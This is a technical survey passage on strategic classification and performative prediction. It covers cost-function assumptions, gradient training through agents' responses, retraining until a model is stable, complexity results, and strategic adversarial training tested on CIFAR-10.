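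They therefore gave the algorithm a different cost function from the one the simulated spammers followed. They added random noise to the coefficients, in one test enough to rotate the cost vector by about 23 degrees. They also mixed a squared-distance term into the spammers' true cost, making it non-separable, and varied how far spammers were willing to move. For comparison, they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that does not account for manipulation. Their algorithm was more accurate than the SVM even when spammers moved only a little and the assumed cost was substantially wrong. A hybrid, which added the SVM's weights to the assumed cost vector, often did better than either.

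Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, repeated the experiment with less encouraging results. A strategy-blind classifier was right 81% of the time when spammers did not respond to it and about 54% of the time when they did, on balanced data where guessing would give 50%. The 2016 algorithm reached about 69% when the true cost was almost purely linear. As squared distance made up more of the cost, its accuracy quickly fell to 50%, below that of the strategy-blind classifier. Hardt and colleagues had rescaled the costs to vary the amount of manipulation, so the two experiments may not have simulated equally determined spammers. Still, the later result makes it hard to rely on the algorithm when the true cost is not separable.

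Both experiments simulated the spammers and gave every user the same costs, including honest reviewers who would lose no revenue by deleting a link. The results show how the algorithm performs when the cost function has errors but agents still behave as the theory assumes.

### Whether one direction can always be free

Sundaram and colleagues object that separable costs are unrealistic for a reason that is easy to overlook. If staying put is free, then for any two feature vectors x and z, moving from x to z or from z to x must also be free. The proof takes two lines. Since staying at x costs nothing, c₂(x) is at most c₁(x), and the same holds for z. Adding these inequalities gives

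$$\bigl[c_2(z)-c_1(x)\bigr]+\bigl[c_2(x)-c_1(z)\bigr]\le 0$$

At least one of the brackets must be zero or negative, and the move it describes is free.

Their example is a student whose true average is 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature. Appearing to have the reverse averages would surely cost this student something, and a student with the reverse averages would also face a cost to appear as the first. No separable cost function can make both changes costly. The Apontador cost function has the same flaw. Removing links costs a spammer 1 per standard deviation, but losing followers earns a credit of 1 per standard deviation, so a spammer who does both at once can remove the links at no cost.

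Allowing several separable costs doesn't by itself remove the problem. If staying put is free under each of them, then for any two points, each cost makes moving in at least one direction free, and the agent can use that move. Hardt and colleagues can represent every cost function as a minimum of separable costs only because some of those costs are positive even when the agent stays where it is.

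The objection seems decisive wherever people have different strengths, as in most school admissions. It is weaker where features have actual prices. A family with 200 books can pass for one with 50 at no expense, and that is a realistic assumption. Podimata describes separable costs as suitable when reaching a set of features costs the same wherever the agent started. The reduction to one threshold depends on this property, so a decision maker who rejects it cannot rely on the theorem.

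Levanon and Rosenfeld point out a practical problem with linear costs, which is that an agent can move at no cost in any direction that doesn't raise the sum of its features weighted by the cost vector. If the published rule's weights are not exactly parallel to the cost vector, some of these directions also raise the agent's score, and every agent can keep moving that way until it is accepted. Both teams therefore mixed a squared-distance term into the cost when they tested their classifiers.

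The strategic maximum also assumes that Jury publishes a rule without randomness. Podimata reports that Braverman and Garg showed that the most accurate policy may have to be random, although a lottery for loans can be hard to defend legally.

### Training through the response

Engineers usually train a classifier by gradient descent. They measure how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, adjust the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. Levanon and Rosenfeld apply this method directly to the strategic objective. At each step they compute how every agent in the training data would respond to the current classifier, measure the loss on the changed features, and work out how a small change in the weights would alter both the classifier's decisions and the agents' responses.

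An agent's response is hard to optimize against because it isn't smooth. The agent goes all the way to the boundary if the cost of acceptance is 1.99 but doesn't move at all if it is 2.01, so there is no gradient to follow at the jump. Levanon and Rosenfeld replace the yes-or-no decision in the agent's calculation with a smooth curve, so that the response changes gradually with the weights. They then solve the smoothed problem as a series of easier ones, using software that also computes how the solution depends on its inputs.

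On the Apontador data, this method restored accuracy to about 80%, close to the 81% the ordinary classifier achieved when nobody changed their features. It used the same mixed cost as the spammers, an advantage the 2016 algorithm didn't have. On data about firms in financial distress, it beat a neural network that ignored strategic behavior by roughly 15 percentage points.

Levanon and Rosenfeld also tested cases in which the decision maker misjudges how agents will respond. In one artificial data set, agents could move twice as far as the decision maker believed. Training on the mistaken cost gave 74% accuracy, against nearly 100% with the true cost. Training for the worst case over a range of plausible costs gave 91%. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld later developed this worst-case training for linear classifiers and proved that their algorithm converges to the best worst-case solution. They also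 showed that the most an agent can raise its score depends on how heavily the classifier weights features that are easy to change, so their training penalizes those weights in particular.

A classifier that wrongly models how agents respond can be less accurate than one that ignores their responses. In another artificial example, agents could move only along a curve. A classifier trained on the assumption that they could move freely was right 52% of the time, compared with 89% for one that ignored strategic behavior and 98% for one that estimated the curve from the data.

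Podimata notes that this approach has no theoretical guarantees, and that critics doubt whether the smoothing is legitimate. In the settings that motivate the field, people either get the loan or don't, and a smooth loss that reflects this is often infeasible to find. The classifier must also be linear in the features that agents can change, though it can be arbitrarily complex in the others. The financial-distress network met this condition because firms could alter only their latest figures.

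The method can reduce the burden on qualified agents. Levanon and Rosenfeld give an extreme case in which a perfectly accurate rule makes qualified agents spend almost everything they gain from acceptance. But many rules can be about equally accurate while imposing very different costs on agents. They added a penalty for these costs to the training objective, which considerably improved outcomes for credit applicants with little or no loss of accuracy.

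### Neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary can curve in any direction, and no formula gives an agent's best response to it. The usual workaround is to simulate agents that move in small steps to increase the network's raw score minus the cost of moving. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) points out that these agents can incur costs greater than the value of acceptance, because the simulation rewards higher scores even though a real applicant cares only about passing.

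Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, restate the agent's problem as a search for the cheapest change that gets it accepted, subject to a cost below 2. They solve it with Lagrange multipliers, which are penalties that rise while a proposed change breaks one of the conditions. When the classifier is a neural network, the search can get stuck at a solution that is only better than its neighbors, so it may miss the true best response. Geary and colleagues therefore discard any proposed change that fails to win acceptance or costs too much. A rational agent could carry out every manipulation that remains, so a method that finds more of them is more accurate. Against networks trained on loan data, the older method found a successful manipulation for 5% of applicants and the new one for 21%. The new method found more on eight of nine data sets.

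They then use these responses in training. The gradient of the loss l with respect to the weights θ has two parts:

$$\frac{dl}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial l}{\partial\theta}+\frac{\partial l}{\partial\Delta}\,\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}$$

The first term measures how the loss would change if agents kept their current features, and the second adds the effect of their moving again. The school example shows why the second term matters. With a threshold of 0.5, everyone who started between 0.3 and 0.5 has moved to 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.51 would lower the error rate only from 20% to 19%, because nearly all of them would move again, to 0.51. If they stayed at 0.5, the same change would shut them all out and cut the error rate to 1%. Geary and colleagues calculate the second term by differentiating the equations that any best response must satisfy, which shows how the response will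 shift without solving the agent's problem again.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Refitting, older response | Refitting, new response | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.8% | 67.6% | 81.3% | 85.5% |
| Credit card default | 81.6% | 81.3% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Employee | 74.9% | 76.6% | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.2% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.2% |
| Houses | 93.3% | 93.2% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
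| HR Analytics | 78.8% | 80.3% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Mobile c36 | 62.2% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 64.5% |
| Statlog | 71.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| Water quality | 60.1% | 57.6% | 58.3% | 62.3% |

*Accuracy of neural networks after simulated agents respond, from Geary and colleagues. "Refitting" uses only the first term of the gradient.*

Training with both terms gave the best result on six of the nine data sets and tied with ordinary training on another. The average gain over ordinary training was only about 2 percentage points, and some of the differences between methods are within the margin of error. On the mobile c36 data, refitting with the new response beat the full gradient by more than 21 points, so Geary and colleagues overstate their results by calling the improvement consistent.

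The simulation also doesn't closely resemble any real population. Geary and colleagues let agents change every feature equally easily, and set the cost so that about half the points in each data set could get past an ordinary linear classifier. One of the data sets describes drinking water quality rather than people. The comparison is a fair test of which method best solves the mathematical problem, but it provides little evidence of how much accuracy a bank would gain.

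Better optimization can't remove every loss. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that neural networks, which can approximate practically any rule when features stay fixed, lose this ability once agents respond. For example, when cost depends on distance, a rule that accepts a point also accepts every agent close enough to move there. If a small cluster of qualified agents is surrounded by unqualified ones, no published rule can accept the cluster alone, however flexible the network and however well the decision maker knows the costs.

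## Retraining until the model is stable

A decision maker who commits first has to predict how agents will respond, and a wrong guess about their costs can leave it worse off than if it had ignored their responses. Engineers who run spam filters and credit models usually just refit the model when the data change. Perdomo and colleagues study this practice as an algorithm in which the decision maker deploys a model, waits for people to react, refits the model to the new data, and repeats. The decision maker doesn't need to know what the agents want or what it costs them to change their features. The theory instead assumes a limit on how far the data as a whole move when the model changes.

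### Stable and optimal models

Each data point z contains features and an outcome, and either may change in response to the deployed model θ. The distribution map D itself stays fixed, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data. In symbols, the performative risk is

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

A performatively optimal model minimizes this risk, while a performatively stable one meets a different condition:

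$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]$$

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that result from deploying it. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is instead tested on the data that its own deployment would produce. In strategic classification, the optimal model is the rule that Jury looks for when it commits first.

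Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the chance of heads is ½ + (μ + εθ)X. The model predicts that chance as ½ + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, which counts as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin has a bias of μ regardless of the prediction, and a more confident prediction biases it further in the predicted direction.

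Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Each refit replaces θ with the coin's lean under the previous model, which is 0.2 + 0.2θ. If θ starts at 0, retraining moves it to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to 0.25.

| θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% | 0.1886 |
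| 0.25 (stable) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's predictions come true exactly, so a forecaster might reasonably prefer it. The optimal model's predictions are exaggerated, but its loss is lower because the exaggeration makes the coin easier to predict. A defender who only counts wrong decisions doesn't have the forecaster's reason to accept the stable model's higher risk.

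### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues measure how strongly data react to a model with the earth mover's distance W₁. This is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move data points to turn one distribution into another. The distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models,

$$W_1\bigl(D(\theta),D(\theta')\bigr)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

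Individual agents may still change their behavior abruptly. In the school example, a slight rise in the threshold can take an applicant from raising a score by nearly 0.2 to not raising it at all. But few applicants are that close to giving up, and raising the threshold by 0.01 changes scores by less than 0.004 on average. The school's distribution map is therefore 0.4-sensitive.

The theorem also needs two properties of the loss. It must be γ-strongly convex in θ, which means that it curves upward at least as much as a parabola with second derivative γ. It must also be β-smooth, so that moving a data point or the parameters by one unit changes the gradient by at most β. If

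$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point.

The proof compares what happens after two different deployments. Let G(θ) be the model that retraining on D(θ) returns.

1. G(θ′) has the lowest average loss on D(θ′), so the gradient of that loss is zero there (leaving aside models at the edge of the allowed range).
2. Now replace D(θ′) with D(θ). The data move by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ on average, so the gradient at G(θ′) grows to at most εβ‖θ − θ′‖.
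3. Under strong convexity, the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum. The new minimum, G(θ), can therefore be no farther from G(θ′) than that gradient divided by γ.

Together these steps give

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

When εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Retraining doesn't change the stable model, so every other model moves toward it. In the coin example, γ and β are both 2, so εβ/γ equals ε, which is 0.2. Each round therefore cuts the distance to the stable model to a fifth, from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

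A second theorem bounds the distance between stable and optimal models. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, then every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. For the coin, with θ between 0 and 1, the bound is 0.4 and the actual distance is 0.083.

These results assume that the decision maker sees the whole distribution after each deployment. Perdomo and colleagues also prove a version for samples, but the number of examples it requires grows exponentially with the number of features. They prove similar results for a procedure that needs less computation because it takes a single gradient step between deployments, but that guarantee holds only for weaker reactions to the deployed model.

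### What happens without the conditions

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. Take the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and let the outcome y equal εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it is convex but not strongly convex. If the current θ is positive, y is positive too, and the loss is lowest at −1. Once θ is −1, y is negative and the loss is lowest at 1, so retraining alternates between the two forever, however weakly the outcome reacts to the model. In another example, the loss has a sharp corner and retraining also fails to converge.

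Sensitivity matters in the same way. With squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, each retraining replaces θ with 1 + εθ. If ε is 1, θ grows by 1 each time and no stable model exists. If ε is greater than 1, a stable model exists, but retraining moves θ further from it.

The data can also react abruptly. Suppose the outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1, and again no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common when institutions act on a cutoff. Public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and actual graduation rates jump at that point.

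Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem by assuming that the data depend on the model's parameters only through its predictions. Squared loss is strongly convex in the predictions, even for a neural network, so retraining converges if the data change only slightly when the predictions change. In their simulated example, people whom the model is likely to reject randomly resample some of their features, like users who reword a post after a moderation system has blocked it.

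The trade-off is that the result uses a stricter measure of how far the data move, the χ² divergence, which is infinite if people adopt features that nobody had under another model. Best-responding applicants do almost exactly this, because they cluster at the threshold, and when it moves, the cluster moves to a place where there was none before. So the result covers people who try again at random, but not attackers who make the smallest change that will get them through.

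### A school that stops too early

The theorem doesn't cover the school's loss either, because that loss counts errors and is neither convex nor smooth. Retraining still settles, but on the wrong threshold. Suppose the school starts with a threshold of 0.5 and can change it in steps of 0.01. After each admission round, it learns who was qualified and picks the threshold that would have made the fewest errors on the scores it saw. If several thresholds are tied, it keeps the current one.

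After the first round, unqualified applicants are clustered at 0.5, so raising the threshold to 0.51 seems to cut the error rate from 20% to 1%. The school moves to 0.51, and the cluster moves there too, now including the qualified applicants who started between 0.50 and 0.51. With every step, the cluster gains qualified applicants and loses unqualified ones, so excluding it looks less beneficial.

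| Current threshold | Errors now | Errors if the school raised it by 0.01 and nobody responded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.51 | 19% | 2% |
| 0.55 | 15% | 6% |
| 0.59 | 11% | 10% |
| 0.60 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 21% |

At a threshold of 0.60, half the pile is qualified, and the school stops there with an error rate of 10%. A threshold of 0.70 would produce no errors. Every threshold from 0.60 to 0.70 is stable, so a school that started at 0.70 would stay there. A school that retrains from below stops at the first stable threshold, 0.60, which has the highest error rate in that range. Retraining in smaller steps would take longer but stop at the same threshold.

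Starting with a higher threshold doesn't reliably help. At 0.80 the school rejects qualified applicants between 0.50 and 0.60, and judging by its data, a threshold of 0.50 would have made no mistakes. The school lowers its threshold to 0.50, then climbs to 0.60 again. The rule for ties also matters. At 0.60 nobody has a score between 0.40 and 0.60, so every threshold in that gap gives the same decisions on the existing data. A school that chose the lowest would fall to 0.40, return to 0.50 in the next round, and repeat the climb forever.

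### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit data set, about 45% of them from borrowers who had defaulted. A simulated bank predicts default with logistic regression. Applicants can alter three of the ten features, namely the share of their credit they use, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant's net benefit is the fall in their risk score minus the squared distance between their original and altered features, divided by 2ε. Their best response is to shift each of the three features by ε times its weight in the model.

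Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. The theorem's condition was stricter than necessary here. With the bank's settings, it requires ε to be below about 0.02, and 0.01 was the only value Perdomo and colleagues tried that met it. The theorem covered none of the runs that took single gradient steps, but those also converged when ε was small. In a version with only two features, the stable model was close to the optimal one.

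These applicants are much easier to handle than the school's because they all shift by the same amount, whether or not it changes the bank's decision, and none of them stops at a boundary. As with Hennessy and Goodhart's formula, changing the model's constant term by the right amount would cancel the entire shift. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works, but it is little help in understanding applicants who care only whether they get the loan.

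### Optimizing the risk directly

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, argue that the field had been aiming at the wrong target. They compare a stable model to a member of an online echo chamber, whose opinions sound right to the people who already share them. Their proof that stability can be worthless takes one line of algebra. Let the data be the single point z = εθ, and let the loss be −βθz + γθ²/2. The performative risk is then

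$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\Bigl(\frac{\gamma}{2}-\varepsilon\beta\Bigr)\theta^2$$

Suppose γ and β are 1, ε is 0.75, and θ ranges from −1 to 1. The conditions of the convergence theorem all hold, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. If θ starts at 1, where the risk is at its minimum of −0.25, it moves to 0.75, then 0.56, and converges to 0, where the risk is at its maximum of 0. The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models is 1.5, which rules out no models here because every model is within 1 of the stable model at 0.

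In this example the trouble begins when ε exceeds γ/(2β), half the limit for convergence. Miller and colleagues show that this threshold applies more generally. Below it, the performative risk is convex if the data that results from deploying an average of two models is no harder to predict than a mixture of the data that results from deploying each. A decision maker can then find the optimal model by trying small changes and moving in the direction that lowers the risk. For some distribution maps the risk can be convex however strong the reaction, as when a forecast of an election margin shifts the actual margin by an amount proportional to the model's parameters.

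Following the risk downhill takes many deployments, so they propose a method with two stages. The decision maker first estimates the distribution map from a range of deployments, then chooses the model with the lowest risk under that estimate. In the coin example, the decision maker observes a lean of 0.2 after deploying θ = 0 and 0.24 after deploying θ = 0.2. If the decision maker knows that the lean changes in a straight line, these two observations give μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and the optimal model is 0.2/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.333. Retraining uses the same two deployments to reach 0.24.

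The school could do the same. After its first round, nobody has a score between 0.3 and 0.5, which is strong evidence that applicants can raise their scores by 0.2. The school could use this to go straight to a threshold of 0.70. It could also experiment without making that inference. At 0.60, the school would predict from its data that a threshold of 0.61 would cause 11% errors, but if it tried 0.61 it would find only 9%, because applicants would respond. Retraining misses both opportunities because it assumes the latest data will stay the same.

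This brings back some of the assumptions that retraining was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide that the coin's lean follows a straight line, or that all applicants have the same reach, and the resulting model will be wrong if that assumption is false. But a decision maker can check these assumptions against the data from each new deployment, which is harder with a cost function chosen in advance.

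### When retraining goes in circles

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, also criticize retraining. They describe the usual practice as secrecy followed by repeated short-sighted corrections, and warn that it may never converge or may end at a poor rule. They prefer to estimate manipulation costs and allow for them in advance, an approach they tested on phone users in Kenya. They explain it with a Monte Carlo simulation in which a policymaker scores a randomly drawn artificial population on two behaviors. One behavior predicts better but is much easier to manipulate, and some people manipulate more easily than others.

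A simplified version of this set-up shows how retraining can alternate between two bad rules. Suppose the right decision has a variance of 1 across the population. The first behavior equals the right decision plus noise with a variance of 0.1, and the second equals it plus noise with a variance of 1. Only the first can be manipulated. Because people differ in how well they do it, giving this behavior a weight of b adds noise with a variance of 10b². (The constant term takes care of the average shift.)

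The first rule gives the manipulable behavior a weight of 0.83. People then manipulate it so much that it becomes nearly useless as a predictor, and retraining cuts its weight to 0.07. People then have little reason to manipulate it, so it becomes a good predictor again and its weight goes back up to 0.78. The weight eventually alternates between about 0.75 and 0.08. The mean squared error is 3.3 at the higher weight and 0.42 at the lower one, compared with 1 for giving everyone the average score. Retraining never reaches the stable rule, which has a weight of 0.31 and an error of 0.34, close to the lowest possible error of 0.33.

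A stable model would serve the policymaker well here, but it is hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, methods other than retraining face this difficulty too. When εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. It is therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and researchers doubt that any efficient algorithm for this exists. The problem is just as hard when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. The paper also proves that any method that learns only by retraining and observing the result may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

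Adding a penalty on large parameters can raise γ until the condition holds again. But Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may eliminate the equilibria worth finding. With an extreme penalty, the model would be stable because it hardly reacts to the data.

Hardt and colleagues showed that finding the best rule in strategic classification can be NP-hard. One can instead change the decision on one feature vector at a time until no single change helps, but Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a rule at which this search would stop is hard in the worst case (PLS-hard). Whether stable rules are hard to find in the standard strategic model is still open. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that finding them may be easier, because the payoffs have a special structure, but they prove hardness for a variant in which the decision maker can also influence the costs of manipulation.

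### Mixing several models

Farina and Perdomo get past these barriers by letting the decision maker choose at random among several models. A mixture q is stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produces:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta)\bigr]\;\le\;\min_{\theta'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\bigl[\ell(z;\theta')\bigr]$$

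Farina and Perdomo find such mixtures with online learning algorithms, which update a model after each new observation. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the single model that does best on the same data. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round tends to zero. They prove that if a decision maker runs any no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T deployed models at random, the resulting mixture is stable up to the average regret.

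The proof is short because average regret and the stability of a mixture are defined in almost the same way. Both compare the deployed models with a fixed alternative on the data that the deployed models produced. They differ only in that regret uses one observation per round and stability uses the whole distribution, and the resulting sampling errors average out. The proof needs no assumption about the distribution map, since no-regret guarantees hold even if an opponent chooses each observation after seeing the model.

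When the loss is strongly convex, ordinary retraining needs only two changes to qualify. The decision maker must refit on all the data collected so far, not only the latest batch, and randomize over the resulting models at the end. In the example with the abrupt jump, a model that starts at 1 moves to 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½, which is also the optimal model. If the policymaker with two behaviors fits each new rule to all the data since the first deployment, the alternation dies out and the weight on the manipulable behavior settles at 0.31.

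Pooling the data stops the cycling, but retraining can still reinforce a bad model. In the example by Miller and colleagues, it still leads to the worst model, only more slowly. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can maximize the risk, and leave open under which conditions stable models are also optimal.

With randomization, the definition assumes that people respond to the particular model drawn for them. This fits students who receive help because of a prediction better than it fits strategic agents such as spammers. A spammer who doesn't know which filter will judge a message has to respond to the whole mixture, and may produce data that none of the individual models would have produced.

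A more practical problem is that reaching stability can take too many deployments. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the regret bound for gradient descent shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of rounds, so getting within a tolerance τ of stability takes on the order of 1/τ² deployments. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of deployments to roughly d·log(1/τ) for a model with d parameters. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments instead of a million, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

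Their algorithm deploys a model, estimates the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data, and uses the gradient's direction to rule out part of the remaining space of models. It repeats this with a model from the space that is left until that space is small enough, then computes each deployed model's weight in the mixture without further deployments. Farina and Perdomo prove that for small tolerances no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

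They also show that if the loss is well behaved and εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in their mixture gives a single model that is stable in the original sense. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail. All of these guarantees require a convex loss. In one of their examples, the loss is non-convex and every mixture is far from stable.

### What stability is worth to a defender

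A stable model ends the cycle of refitting and redeploying, which saves money and makes the system predictable. Stability is also easy to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* notes that a decision maker only has to refit the model on the data it produces, whereas confirming that a model is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data each would produce.

That ease is also a weakness. When retraining no longer changes a spam filter, its operators have learned only that no other filter would do better against the spam that this one attracts, but they may conclude that they have done all they can. The school at 0.60 is in this position. One in ten of its decisions is wrong, all the errors are successful manipulations, and every change it can evaluate with its data looks useless or harmful. Before treating a stable model as finished, a defender should try deliberately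 changing it in several ways and measure the errors after attackers have responded.

Stability may not last, either. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies data that react to the model but also drift for outside reasons, as when spammers find a new product to sell. The stable model then moves, and retraining follows it closely only if the drift is slow. But if at least half the data at any time come from sources that ignore the model, retraining can tolerate the rest being twice as sensitive to it.

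In the basic theory, attackers also have no memory. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. Attackers who have already developed a way around one filter will probably keep using it against the next. Farina and Perdomo extend their no-regret result to data that depend on the whole history of deployments, but the extended result still compares the deployed models with alternatives only on the data that actually arrived.

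Retraining also relies on data from attacks that have already succeeded. The school goes through ten thresholds before it reaches 0.60, with error rates that fall from 20% to 11%, and it can do this only because it finds out who was really qualified. Björkegren and colleagues consider policymakers who see the correct labels in their training data but not once the rule is in use, and without those later labels they can't start retraining. This approach is probably acceptable for a spam filter that gets regular reports from its users, but a bank may not find out that applicants have learned to game its credit model until the loans go bad.

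## Defending against a set of plausible goals

Defenders often know something about their attackers before the first attack. An email provider, for example, knows that spammers want their messages delivered. Adversarial training does not use this knowledge. Ehrenberg and colleagues propose using it in a method they call strategic training, which keeps the adversary's set S but trains only against goals that the defender lists in advance.

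### Goals as a table of payoffs

Ehrenberg and colleagues write the attacker's gains as a utility matrix u, with a row for each true class y and a column for each label ŷ. In a strategic attack, the attacker picks the permitted change that leads to the most valuable label:

$$\delta_u(x,y)=\arg\max_{\delta\in S}\;u\bigl(y,\,f(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

If no permitted change leads to a better label than the current one, the attacker leaves the input alone.

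Vorobeychik distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any error, from targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen label. An untargeted attacker's matrix has 0 for every correct label and 1 for every wrong one, while a targeted attacker's matrix has 1s only in the chosen label's column. In malware detection, the matrix needs just one positive entry, for a malicious program that is classified as harmless.

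In the school example, the opponents differ only in how they value decisions about qualified applicants:

| Opponent | Unqualified, accepted | Unqualified, rejected | Qualified, accepted | Qualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every applicant, to be accepted | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only unqualified applicants, to be accepted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An opponent who wants any error | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

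*Utility matrices for the school's opponents, each written as one row.*

A defender who isn't sure which matrix is right can put several into a set U and prepare for whichever does the most damage:

$$\min_f\;\max_{u\in U}\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x+\delta_u(x,y)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

### What a set of goals covers

Adversarial training and ordinary training are the two extremes of this objective. Suppose the loss counts errors and U contains every possible matrix. An attacker who wants any error will cause one on every input where it can. No other attacker can cause more errors, because all attackers can make the same changes to an input. The untargeted matrix is therefore always the worst in U, and the objective becomes the adversarial objective that Mądry and colleagues use.

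At the other extreme, U contains only a matrix of zeros. This attacker gains nothing from any label and changes no inputs, so the defender only has to minimize errors on unaltered data.

Between these extremes, U may contain infinitely many matrices, but the defender can often replace them all with the matrix of one representative attacker. Suppose the defender knows which errors an attacker might want, but not how much the attacker values each one. The representative attacker values each of those errors at 1 and everything else at 0, so it causes an error on every input where one of them is within reach. On any other input, no attacker in the family gains by turning a correct label into a wrong one, and if the classifier was already wrong, the representative attacker leaves the mistake in place. Therefore, for any classifier, the representative attacker causes at least as many errors as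 any other attacker in the family.

The school can use this shortcut if it knows that no applicant wants to be rejected, even if it doesn't know whether qualified applicants will bother to raise their scores. The only error on its list is then accepting an unqualified applicant, so the representative is the opponent in the middle row above. Any threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 guarantees at most 20% errors, half the 40% the school must allow for when the opponent might want any error.

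To get this guarantee for the whole family, however, the school has to plan as if qualified applicants won't help, so it has no reason to prefer 0.7, the threshold that works perfectly if they do.

The argument also depends on counting every error equally. Engineers train neural networks with smoother losses that penalize confident mistakes more heavily. Under such a loss, another member of the family may do more damage than the representative.

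### Animals and vehicles

Ehrenberg and colleagues tested strategic training on CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. In one experiment with ResNet18, a widely used image network, the attackers gained only when the classifier mistook an animal for a vehicle or vice versa. For example, they gained when it mistook a cat for a truck, but not when it mistook a cat for a dog.

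| Goal assumed in training | Unaltered images | Attackers who want a change of category | Attackers who want any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% |
| A change of category | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% |

*Accuracy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, from Ehrenberg and colleagues.*

When the defender guessed the goal correctly, strategic training raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points on unaltered images and 6 points under attack. Limiting the attacker's goal made a larger difference. In the top row, the adversarially trained network is right 45.5% of the time against attackers who want any error and 67.4% of the time against those who want a change of category, a gain of nearly 22 points with no change in training. An adversarially trained network may therefore be much safer than its adversarial accuracy suggests.

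An attacker who would accept any of several targets can succeed more often than the average success rate per target suggests. Suppose an attacker can get a model to classify 10% of cat pictures as each of the four kinds of vehicle. If any vehicle will do, the attacker succeeds on 10% of cats when the same pictures work for all four, and on 40% when no picture works for more than one. The average per target is 10% in both cases. An untargeted test doesn't measure this success rate either, because it also counts cats classified as dogs. In *Group Based Robustness*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues found that the usual targeted and untargeted measures misjudge how well a model withstands attacks from one set of classes to another, and they defined a separate measure for this case.

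The attackers in the CIFAR-10 experiment valued errors that confuse animals with vehicles. These make up 48 of the 90 possible errors among the ten classes, or more than half, so a short list of goals doesn't explain the gains. These errors are probably harder to cause, because a cat, for example, looks more like a dog than like a truck.

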